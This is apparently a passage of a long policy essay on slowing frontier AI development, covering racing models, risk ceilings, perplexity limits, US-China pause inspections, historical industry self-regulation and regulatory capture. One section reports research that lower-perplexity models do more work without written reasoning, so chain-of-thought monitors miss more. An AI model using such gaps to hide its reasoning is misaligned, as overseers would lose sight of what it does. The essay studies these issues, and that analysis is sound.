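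Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Constitutions usually bind because they are hard to amend and judges enforce them, but a signer can stop complying with the accord without repealing it. The accord's text leaves open turning the four layers into law later. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

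Writing the layers into law would add enforcement, but each company would still choose its own speed. In Gan's model of racing labs, a compulsory safety share of 25 percent cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent because the labs respond by racing faster. With more safety work done, an extra month of delay removes less risk, while the prize for finishing early stays the same, so each lab has less reason to wait.

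Smaller improvements have a similar effect. With a safety share of 10 percent, the labs raise capability research to 59 percent and the risk falls to 67.5 percent. Gan also considers audits that make safety research 25 percent more productive. The audits would lower the risk to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed, but the labs speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent.

The model probably exaggerates how far companies would go. A lab that uses 25 percent of its computing power for safety and 75 percent for capability research has none left to serve customers. The modelled labs can do this because their payoffs leave out revenue earned during the race, but a real company needs that revenue to keep operating. Gan's model also omits the monitoring itself. An auditor who persuaded a board to shut down a dangerous system could achieve more than these figures imply, although the accord would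 not penalize a board that ignored the warning.

### Limiting speed, risk or the use of computing power

A rule meant to slow the race has to limit something more closely connected to speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six types of limit, most of them based on proposals from the AI Futures Project.

| Type of limit | What it requires | What a regulator must observe |
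|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research | How the company classifies its computing power, and what safety research it publishes |
| Safety floor | More computing power for safety, at the expense of customers only | The same as for compute floors |
| Pause for customers | No capability or safety research; all computing power serves customers | That no computing power trains or improves models |
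| Pause with safety research | No capability research; its computing power goes to safety | That capability research has stopped and the safety research is real |
| Model lag | Capability research may use only models from some months earlier | Which model the researchers are using |
| Risk ceiling | The monthly risk of catastrophe stays below a cap | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

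Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This model lag is short compared with the AI Futures Project's example of nine months.

Compute floors, pauses and lags cause a predictable delay, but nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces risk, so their effect on risk is uncertain. A risk ceiling fixes the level of risk and lets the delay vary. In Gan's scenario, the same ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as expected, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A company worried about its rivals would probably prefer the predictable delay, while the public might prefer the predictable risk.

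Legislators cannot always promise both a maximum risk and a maximum delay. Gan's ceiling on risk is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. Without further safety research, the most advanced model in the scenario would carry about 57 times the permitted risk. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, bringing that risk down to the ceiling would take 17.2 months at the expected productivity. Development may last at most 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as expected, it will need more than 30 months, and no rule can keep both promises.

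Gan finds a policy that keeps both promises when productivity is at least 69 percent of what was expected. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research and then develops at the original speed, a year late. Because computing power quadruples during that year, the developer can maintain that speed with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The modelled risk falls from 75 to 8 percent. But customers get no service for 30 months, which few companies could survive, so the result is better evidence about what is technically possible than about what a legislature would pass.

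A poorly chosen limit can increase the danger. Gan tests the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, setting each rule to use about a year of delay where possible. Compute floors lower the risk by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause with safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. A risk ceiling can lower the risk by as much as 74 points or raise it by as much as 24, and a model lag can lower it by as much as 36 or raise it by as much as 12. The ceiling and the lag slow development mainly near the end, when the systems are most capable, so companies spend more months running dangerous models. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag raises the risk by 16.8 points. Amodei's lag is much shorter than the one in this test, so its effect in either direction would presumably be smaller.

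These results favour compute floors and early pauses, but both depend on distinguishing safety research from capability research. Gan notes the AI Futures Project's warning that this is hard, and a company under pressure has a reason to label capability research as safety research. Both limits may therefore be harder to enforce than a lag, because a regulator can more easily check which model the researchers are using.

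### Perplexity as a trigger

OpenAI wants to tie a limit to the capability of the models themselves. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower values mean better predictions.

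In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques for building AI use intelligence that comes from pretraining. If surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, a single measure can track general progress, even when AI systems do much of the development work. He published OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as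 a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other programs read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

Some evidence supports tying the limit to that milestone. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing down their reasoning, so a monitor that reads this reasoning would miss more of what the model does. Falling perplexity can therefore indicate that an existing safeguard is becoming less effective, even if it cannot be used to predict which dangerous ability will appear next.

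Perplexity also has an advantage over limits on computing power, the most common trigger in earlier proposals. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so a fixed limit becomes looser every year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

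Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but wrote that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

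A perplexity limit can miss large differences in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

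Developers could also manipulate the score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, because it would give every Z a very low probability, and it could stay within the limit while being just as useful. An inspector with access to the model could catch a trick this crude, but subtler ones might be harder to find.

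Even honest developers may get different scores for equally good predictions. Models split text into pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,050. If the first splits the passage into 1,500 tokens and the second into 1,750, their losses per token are 0.7 and 0.6. If the limit is 0.7, the second model appears to have passed it, while the first has only just reached it. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this difference.

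OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and leaves out progress after pretraining, and his proposal includes "other measurements". Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other pacing proposals, and could be one component of a better system. A rule could take effect when a model reaches a threshold on either perplexity or a test of its abilities after all training, so that a company could not avoid the rule by staying short of just one threshold. Lorica would also track how much of the work of building new models AI does. That measure is closer to Kaplan's greatest worry, self-improvement without human oversight.

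A rule needs more than a good trigger. OpenAI's November 30 statement adopted perplexity as a measure but, as Constantin notes, did not specify what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

### If China does not pause

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objects to a slowdown on the grounds that China will not pause. If he is right, the United States could lose its lead under a limit that covers only American companies. Supporters of pacing reply that a limit can be conditional on the other country's restraint, with inspections to confirm it.

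The AI Futures Project has described an arrangement called Plan A, in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in audited facilities.

*Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Its figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements of the United States and China. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. At first, about 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and copying slows as less remains to copy.

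The leader can therefore pause for about a year without being overtaken, even if the follower never pauses. The table gives the modelled risk of a catastrophe caused by either country.

| Arrangement | Modelled risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

On these figures, Bessent's objection is a much better argument against a long pause than against a short one. But the figures depend on the assumption that the first country to complete its most advanced system can also end the danger from the other country's system, for example by defending against it. If each country's development stays dangerous until that country finishes, a 24-month pause by both leaves the risk at 79 percent. Nobody can yet know which assumption is closer to the truth.

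Foreign competition also changes which domestic rule is best. In Gan's model of racing labs, the common rule, which slows development to 69 months, would let the follower overtake after about 13.6 months. The best constant speed that keeps the lead leaves a global risk of 57 percent, and a compute floor that directs more compute to safety research lowers it to 41 percent. A risk ceiling raises the modelled global risk from 80 percent to 97 percent, and a model lag raises it to 87 percent. Both make the leader's systems safer, but they slow the leader so late that the follower catches up when its systems are highly capable but less carefully built.

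A longer pause needs both countries, and it gets harder to maintain over time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats later in the pause can advance faster. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, although neither country's models have improved. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow after a year.

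To keep the chance of timely discovery at 32 percent, inspectors would need to be about twice as effective after two years as at the start. Gan assumes that more effective inspection costs more, and that a country will not pay more for inspection than it gains from the agreement. In the main example, both countries would support the pause until about month 19. They would support it until about month 32 if inspection cost half as much, and would never agree to it if inspection cost twice as much. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, so it would need cheaper inspection, limits on the growth of computing power or some other way to preserve the time to respond.

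Joint safety research could help, because the pause becomes more valuable to both countries if the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety work. The date then moves from month 19 to between months 25 and 26. Better security also helps, since halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time at the start, compared with 1.3 months from halving the growth of its research capacity. In this scenario, stopping research leaks would therefore delay China more than restricting the growth of its computing power, although Gan does not estimate what either policy would cost.

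Countries that are more evenly matched have less time to start the agreement. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for the agreement to start at the assumed cost of inspection.

A country must also be willing to carry out its threat to start racing again. If racing carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader in Gan's model would rather keep waiting than resume racing in response to cheating. The follower can foresee this, so inspection doesn't deter it from cheating. Racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable only after about six months of safety research. At the assumed cost of inspection, the agreement then holds only until about month 10.

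### Too rigid to correct

If a simple majority in the next Congress can repeal a limit, the limit may protect a developer from its rivals now but not from its own lobbyists later. Making repeal difficult helps with this. But legislators have to write the rule before they know how dangerous the systems will be or how well safety research will work, and a rule that is hard for lobbyists to undo may also be hard to revise when new evidence appears.

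In Gan's study of risk ceilings, a regulator that can rule out only the worst outcomes for safety research needs a policy under which customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator can show that the research is at least as productive as expected, a looser policy fulfills the same two promises and the loss falls to 4.1 percent. A law that permanently fixed the stricter policy would impose the larger loss even after the regulator had shown that the looser one was enough.

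Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance the danger proves small, in which case keeping the limit does 10 units of harm. If the danger is real, lifting the limit too early does 40. A permanent rule then has an expected harm of 3. A rule with a review lets officials lift an unnecessary limit, but it also gives companies a chance to talk them into lifting a necessary one. If companies succeed with probability *x* when the danger is real, the expected harm is 28*x*, so the review is worth having only if *x* is below about 11 percent.

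The case for flexibility depends heavily on who conducts the review. A minister who meets the companies every week might easily exceed 11 percent, while an independent body with its own experts might not. Kydland and Prescott suggest a delay before changes take effect, which would give opponents time to respond but would also hold up justified corrections. A legislature could avoid some of this problem by letting a regulator tighten a limit at once but loosen it only after a delay.

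The original rule can also set the conditions for loosening a limit. Pachocki's milestones do this in principle, because the limit would lift when developers had achieved something specific, not when they complained about the burden. Gan cites work by Koh and Sanguanmoo showing that an adaptive speed limit, which changes as people learn more, gives the best worst-case guarantee. A developer that wanted protection only from its own impatience would have little reason to oppose such conditions, provided outsiders decided whether it had met them.

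### When the government wants to race

All of these designs assume that the enforcer wants the limit to hold. But a government that hopes to gain military or economic power from faster AI development has the same temptation to race as the companies it regulates. Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and that on the day of the accord he promised not to "stifle" the technology.

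Such a government could weaken the rule without repealing it, by appointing lenient inspectors, granting exemptions for national security or declining to punish the breaches it found. In the earlier example, evaluators had an 80 percent chance of discovering a secret training run worth $4 billion, so a penalty above $5 billion was enough to deter it. If the government punishes only one in four discovered breaches, the chance of punishment falls to 20 percent and the penalty must again exceed $20 billion.

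One reason to let courts, states and private plaintiffs enforce rules is that they can enforce some of them when a president would rather not. They have less power over a project that the government runs itself or keeps secret. An international agreement can reach further because another country can respond to a breach without American officials' permission, as long as it discovers the breach in time and can credibly threaten to resume racing.

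## Earlier industries that asked for legal limits on themselves

Companies asked for laws restricting their own conduct long before AI. English pottery owners did so in the 1860s, British shopkeepers around 1900, American cigarette makers in 1969 and the chemical company DuPont in 1986. In each case, a firm that restricted itself alone risked losing business to competitors, and a common rule eventually followed. Three of the rules lasted, and the weakest was one that shopkeepers had to adopt town by town.

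### The Staffordshire potteries

In the early 1860s, about 11,000 children and teenagers worked in the potteries of Staffordshire, some from the age of six. Boys turned potters' wheels by hand or carried wet plates into drying rooms heated to 120 degrees Fahrenheit or more. They usually worked 11 or 12 hours a day.

Twenty-six firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned the Home Secretary for "some legislative enactment". They said that an agreement among themselves could not end the harm, because only some employers would join. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, dates the petition to early 1863, while Hutchins and Harrison, in *A History of Factory Legislation*, think the firms wrote it in 1862.

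The bleaching trade had recently shown that this fear was reasonable. In the 1850s, 23 Scottish bleaching firms, a large part of the trade, agreed to a 60-hour week on condition that every firm adopted it. Hutchins and Harrison report that two or three masters defeated the plan.

The pottery owners also had trouble with their workmen, who directed the children. Many of the men drank or idled early in the week, then made up the time with very long days at the end of it, keeping the children with them. *Once a Week*, a magazine that described the petition in September 1863, reported that the owners could not control these men without the Factory Act. The law they wanted would therefore bind the workmen as well as the owners.

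The government's bill went further than many owners liked. It applied the "half-time" system, under which younger children worked about half the day and spent the rest at school. Hansard's *Bill 55 Second Reading*, the record of the June 1864 debate, shows local members of Parliament asking for rules closer to those for mines. They wanted to raise the bill's minimum age for working in the potteries from eight to ten, but to drop the half-time rule for older children. School inspectors quoted in the debate said the schooling rules for mines had achieved very little. The Spectator accused Lord Ingestre, who argued for the owners' view, of trying to defeat the most useful part of the bill.

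Parliament passed the Act that summer with the half-time system in it. In 1867, a manufacturer wrote in a letter quoted by Hutchins and Harrison that nineteen-twentieths of the trade, himself included, had opposed the Act at first, and that the same share would now be unwilling to lose it. These fractions are his guess, but the 26 petitioners were only about 14 percent of the district's 180 potteries, so the industry as a whole never asked for the law.

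Predictions of ruin proved wrong. According to Marx, the difficulties that owners had called insurmountable disappeared within 16 months. Firms found a better way to prepare liquid clay and built cooler drying stoves that used less fuel. Costs did not rise, and exports in 1865 were £138,628 above the average of the previous three years. That increase is hard to reconcile with the warnings, though one good year does not prove that the Act helped trade. Factory owners also had to clean more than 200 workshops, some for the first time in 20 years. The Act stayed in force, and in 1867 Parliament extended similar rules to many other trades.

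The children benefited most, but the larger firms probably benefited too. Small manufacturers had said they could not afford machines to replace the boys at the wheels. Marx thought the Factory Acts hastened the decline of such businesses because complying took capital.

Voluntary limits can also favour large firms. In 1871, cotton manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to shorten their mills' hours for a fixed period. The wealthier ones used the drop in output to expand their business at the expense of small employers. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to help fund the campaign.

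### Shops that could not close

Victorian shopkeepers often agreed to close early, but the agreements often collapsed when one or two shops stayed open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten drapers each earn £2 a week from evening customers and spend £1 of it on light and wages to stay open late. If all ten close early, the customers come during the day, and each draper keeps £2 rather than £1. But if nine close and every evening customer goes to the tenth, that shop makes £19 and the others make nothing from those customers.

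If five shops stayed open, each would make only £3. A shop therefore gains more from breaking the agreement when more of the others keep it, so the agreement is most fragile when nearly every shop closes early.

The Shop Hours Act 1904 let a local authority fix closing hours for a class of shops if two-thirds of the shopkeepers approved, so a single holdout could no longer stop the rest. But the Act left the initiative to each trade in each town, and progress was slow. By June 1905, only Barnsley and Swansea had made closing orders (Hansard, 1905). Both covered only barbers and hairdressers, and the Home Office had not yet confirmed either.

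Barbers may have found it easier to agree because they compete mainly with one another. A customer who finds every barber closed will probably come back the next day, but a grocer who closes may lose a sale to a general store that the order does not cover.

The Act had existed for less than a year by then, so the count understates what it could do. Still, a speaker in the House of Commons said that shop assistants' hours and the pressure on shopkeepers were growing every year, and blamed "violent competition" (Hansard, 1911). Parliament responded by requiring shops to close for half a day each week, whether or not the shopkeepers agreed, though some trades were exempt (Schools History, *Shops Act 1911*). Shop assistants gained a free afternoon, and shops that had relied on late trade lost an advantage.

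The 1904 Act resembles the conditional offers that AI developers have made, since the limit takes effect only once most competitors accept it. Such a rule protects competitors who are willing to limit themselves against the few who are not. It has no effect in a trade where more than a third of competitors want to keep competing.

### Cigarettes leave the air

American cigarette makers asked for a legal limit when television advertising had started to work against them. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials had to donate airtime to anti-smoking messages. In early 1969 the FCC's *In the Matter of Amendment of Part* proposed banning the commercials. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was considering health warnings in all cigarette advertisements.

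In July 1969, Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris told a Senate subcommittee that all nine US cigarette manufacturers would stop advertising on television and radio by September 1970. According to TIME's *Tobacco*, a report from that month, the companies wanted protection from antitrust law because broadcasters might sue them for acting together. The broadcasters stood to lose about $225 million a year and had hoped to phase the advertisements out over three years. Congress instead banned the commercials from January 1971.

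Six radio companies challenged the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising and lost in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971). Judge Skelly Wright's dissent explained why the cigarette companies had wanted the ban. Their advertisements attracted smokers from other brands but seemed to have little effect on how many people smoked. No company could stop advertising without losing customers to its rivals. Yet each commercial obliged stations to broadcast more anti-smoking messages, which drove customers away. A ban on all of them would save the companies about $250 million and remove most of those messages. The same law delayed the FTC's plans and stopped states from imposing stricter rules on cigarette advertising and packaging.

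The companies also tried to limit the remaining anti-smoking messages. They went to court to get airtime to reply, and Judge Butzner ruled against them.

Wright thought the ban had reversed a decline in smoking. Americans smoked 549.2 billion cigarettes in 1967, 528.9 billion in 1969 and 536.4 billion in 1970, and the government expected 546 billion in 1971. But Wright misdated the end of the commercials and most of the anti-smoking messages to January 1, 1970, a year before they left the air. The networks broadcast anti-smoking messages throughout 1970, and more of them than in 1968, so their disappearance cannot explain the increase in 1970. It might explain some of the growth in 1971.

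Later studies suggest that the ban by itself did little to reduce smoking. *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* summarises work by Hamilton and by Bishop and Yoo, who found no significant fall in total demand. Gallet (1999), in *The Effect of the 1971 Advertising Ban on Behavior in the Cigarette Industry*, likewise found that advertising had no significant effect on demand before or after 1971, though it had stimulated competition between companies before the ban. If these studies are right, the public gave up most of the free anti-smoking messages in exchange for removing commercials that mainly led smokers to switch brands. The judges in the majority pointed out that broadcast advertising reached children too young to read a newspaper, and studies of total demand could miss the benefit of protecting them.

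The companies' savings did not last. In *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, Qi (2011) found that the industry's advertising spending dropped sharply after the ban but exceeded its old level within five years. In the model in the published version of the study, 74 percent of the later increase came from the way the firms competed over time and 26 percent from learning. The companies had stopped competing through television advertising and moved to print and other media. A limit on AI developers could have a similar result if it restricted only one way of improving models, which was Anthropic's worry about a limit based on perplexity.

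Established brands may also have gained a more durable benefit, customer loyalty. Holak and Reddy (1986), in *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban*, found that smokers became significantly more likely to keep buying the same brand, although they also became more sensitive to price. Loyal customers help established brands defend their market share, including against newcomers.

Competition that an industry dislikes can be useful to the public. A former FTC economist, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how small cigarette companies once took customers from larger ones with blunt advertisements about the health effects of smoking. The advertisements hurt the industry as a whole but gave smokers information they needed, and the economist thinks they would have continued if the FTC had not regulated them.

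### DuPont turns towards a treaty

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and to make foam. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from cancer-causing ultraviolet light. DuPont made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, and American producers had long argued that the evidence was too weak to justify more regulation.

In 1986, DuPont endorsed worldwide limits on the production of chemicals that harm the ozone layer, as Montague reported in *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*. DuPont (1986) said in a position statement that it wanted any further American rules to be consistent with international agreements.

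Acting alone would have been expensive for DuPont. Its substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, and customers could have bought CFCs from the companies that made the other three-quarters of the supply.

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. DuPont had asked for an international limit on CFCs, but the protocol went further than the company wanted, requiring countries to cut their use rather than just hold it steady. A company spokeswoman said such cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard". The next year DuPont changed its position again and decided to stop making the most damaging CFCs by the end of the century.

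Writing for DuPont in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas said the company's views had followed the best available scientific evidence. Researchers had discovered a seasonal loss of about 40 percent of the ozone over the South Pole, which gave any CFC producer a reason to reconsider. This explains DuPont's decision to phase out CFCs well, but it explains the company's 1986 request for legal limits less well, since a year later the company still saw no imminent danger.

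Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put more weight on profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international rule offered DuPont and a few other producers new, more lucrative markets in substitutes. DuPont had looked for alternatives since the mid-1970s and published a list of candidates in 1980. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, says the company suspended this research after Ronald Reagan took office because it no longer expected regulation. In 1987, its substitutes were still five to seven years from production, but DuPont had a head start on products that nobody would buy without regulation.

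Maxwell and Briscoe also point to the threat of domestic regulation. A rule that applied only in the United States would have burdened DuPont but not its foreign competitors. DuPont's 1986 statement had tied American rules to international ones, and in 1987 the company told Congress that no crisis demanded "unilateral regulation". Fear of an American rule best explains why DuPont asked for an international limit when it did, and it could accept such a limit because it had the prospect of selling substitutes.

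Falkner (2005) adds that firms help shape such treaties because they control the direction of technological change. Governments could not easily judge how fast the world could stop using CFCs without relying on the companies that knew how to replace them. AI developers have a similar advantage when they tell legislators which safeguards are practical.

The Protocol held, and countries made it stricter by repeatedly amending or adjusting it between 1990 and 2016. DuPont (2022) still supported it, but by then the company had little to lose by doing so, because it had spun off its refrigerant business in 2015. The public gained a great deal, since scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

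DuPont and the cigarette makers both had strong commercial reasons for the rules they requested. DuPont's rule protected the ozone layer, while the cigarette makers' rule may have taken some of the most effective health messages off television. A legislator who knew only that the companies expected to profit could not have predicted these different effects.

### How far the cases apply to AI

These four cases leave out industries whose requests failed, so they are not a representative sample. They show that a common rule can end a contest that the competitors dislike, as the helmet rule did in hockey. They also suggest that a rule is less likely to be repealed once firms can make money under it, because they then have little reason to lobby against it. Pottery owners learned that they could do so only after their law had passed, so an industry's early objections to a law may not predict whether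 it will later defend it.

None of the four industries gave up its main source of income. The potteries still sold plates, the shops still sold goods during the day, and the cigarette makers never asked for a limit on cigarettes. DuPont agreed to stop selling a product only when it expected to sell a replacement. A rule that slows the training of better AI models restricts the work that developers expect to produce their future profits, and they have no obvious substitute to sell.

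The gain from cheating is also much larger in AI, and a breach is harder to see.

| Limit | What a firm could gain by breaking it | How others could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Children's hours in potteries | Extra output from cheap labour | Inspectors could visit the workshops |
| Early closing of shops | Other shops' evening customers | Anyone could see that a shop was open |
| Cigarette commercials | Smokers from other brands | Anyone could watch or listen |
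| CFC production | Sales of a cheap chemical | Records of production and trade, and measurements of the air |
| Training of frontier AI | A possibly lasting lead in an enormous market | Inspectors in data centres or evaluators inside companies |

When one draper stayed open late to win customers, the other drapers could respond the next week, but an AI developer that cheats for a few months may keep its lead.

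Legislators can sometimes rewrite a rule to make violations easier to detect. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 limited how long each child could work, but let mill owners start and stop children at different times during a 15-hour day. According to Marx, inspectors could not tell who had exceeded the limit. Owners who obeyed the law complained to Parliament about competitors who broke it. An Act of 1844 then counted every child's hours from when the first child started work in the morning, and required factories to set their clocks by a public clock.

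CFCs were easier to police than secret AI training runs in one respect, because they leave traces in the air that no company can hide. In 2018, scientists reported that air samples showed rising emissions of a banned CFC, and a later study traced much of the increase to eastern China.

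## How a call for regulation can profit the firm that makes it

DuPont and the American cigarette makers expected to make money from the limits they asked for. Critics suspect AI developers of the same, particularly Anthropic, which said in June 2026 that the world should have the option of pausing frontier AI. Economists have described several ways a firm can profit from regulation of its own industry. Each would lead the firm to ask for a different kind of rule, so the details of a request are some evidence of the firm's motive.

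### Keeping competitors out

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can bar new firms from a trade, which no company can do alone. A few large firms each gain enough from such a law to lobby hard for it, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. Economists use the term regulatory capture for regulation that has come to serve the industry instead of the public.

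Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes Stigler and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson would rather have courts apply general laws on harm, fraud and contract, which no single industry wrote. But courts mostly act after harm occurs, so they offer little protection against a catastrophe whose damages the developer could never pay.

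Stigler thought industries would also try to suppress substitutes for their products, as butter producers did with margarine. For a company that sells access to its AI models, the comparable substitute is an open-weight model, which people can run without paying for access. Luis Garicano, a professor at the London School of Economics, thinks this explains Anthropic's warnings. In a post reproduced in Business Insider's *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic’s AI Pause Proposal* (2026), he wrote that if developers "scare the hell out of everyone", governments will naturally forbid open models.

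A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided the rule hurts its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). In their model, a dominant firm gains if the market price rises by more than the firm's own average cost.

Fixed costs are the simplest case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule requires testing and paperwork that cost every AI developer $50 million a year. A large developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5 percent of it on compliance. Ten small developers, each with $100 million in revenue and $20 million in profit, would spend half their revenue, lose $30 million a year each and go out of business.

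Their customers now have $1 billion a year to spend elsewhere. If the large developer keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it recovers the cost of the rule by winning $125 million of that spending. If it wins half of the $1 billion, it ends up $150 million a year better off.

An exemption for small firms removes this advantage. If the rule applied only above $500 million in revenue, the ten small developers would stay open and the large one would lose $50 million a year. A firm that wanted regulation to shut out small competitors should therefore oppose the exemption. In public, the leading developers have mostly supported such exemptions. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* found that the proposals Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had published by mid-July all aimed at a small class of frontier models, and Amodei's November plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

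A threshold can still protect the leaders from a growing company. With the same numbers, a firm just below $500 million that makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar would need another $250 million in sales to cover the cost of crossing it. The firm might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger one. A threshold based on computing power doesn't penalise revenue, but it applies to any newcomer that tries to train a frontier model. If training costs $1 billion, though, a rule that costs $50 million to follow adds only 5 percent.

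Axios expects start-ups and open-source developers to find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would, because those three already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts. Kylan Gibbs, who runs the AI company Inworld and once worked at Google DeepMind, similarly argued that officials trust the company that warned them first, so they consult it when they write the rules.

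Amodei's June proposal would let the government reverse a release, but open-weight developers cannot recall weights they have published, however much they spend.

Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies backed the July letter defending open-weight models. Microsoft organised it, Nvidia signed, and OpenAI added its name later. The signers argued that dependence on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation, in which a developer uses one model's output to help train another.

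Anthropic, which denies ever seeking a ban on open weights, did not sign, and Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He linked distillation to the danger of authoritarian governments overtaking the United States, which may be a good reason for a crackdown. Of everything the company asked for that summer, the crackdown also fits Stigler's prediction best, because it would slow companies that are catching up with Anthropic and place almost no burden on Anthropic itself.

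### Bootleggers and Baptists

People with no commercial interest in a rule often support the same rule as people who would profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists campaigned against Sunday sales of alcohol on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, profited because the legal shops had to close on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law.

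The two groups want the same law for different reasons, so they should disagree about its details. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described how environmental groups and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal both backed a rule that made new American power stations install scrubbers to remove sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned cleaner western coal. The rule reduced pollution, but expensively, and it protected the eastern mines.

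The choice of method could matter as much in AI. A limit on perplexity, for instance, would favour whichever developer gets the most out of the later stages of training. A legislator could accept the campaigners' reasons for a limit and still ask who gains from the chosen measure.

AI has plenty of sincere campaigners, and by late 2026 many of them wanted much more than Anthropic did. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating a slowdown with China, whereas Amodei rejects a pause. In November, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, attacked the company directly in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). If Anthropic had hoped to use such campaigners as cover, they were providing little by then.

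Yandle's account predicts a split like this, but an honest disagreement about the facts would also produce one. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and reads Amodei as believing that domestic measures could be almost enough. Someone who held that view would ask for less even if they owned no shares in Anthropic.

### Weak rules and distant ones

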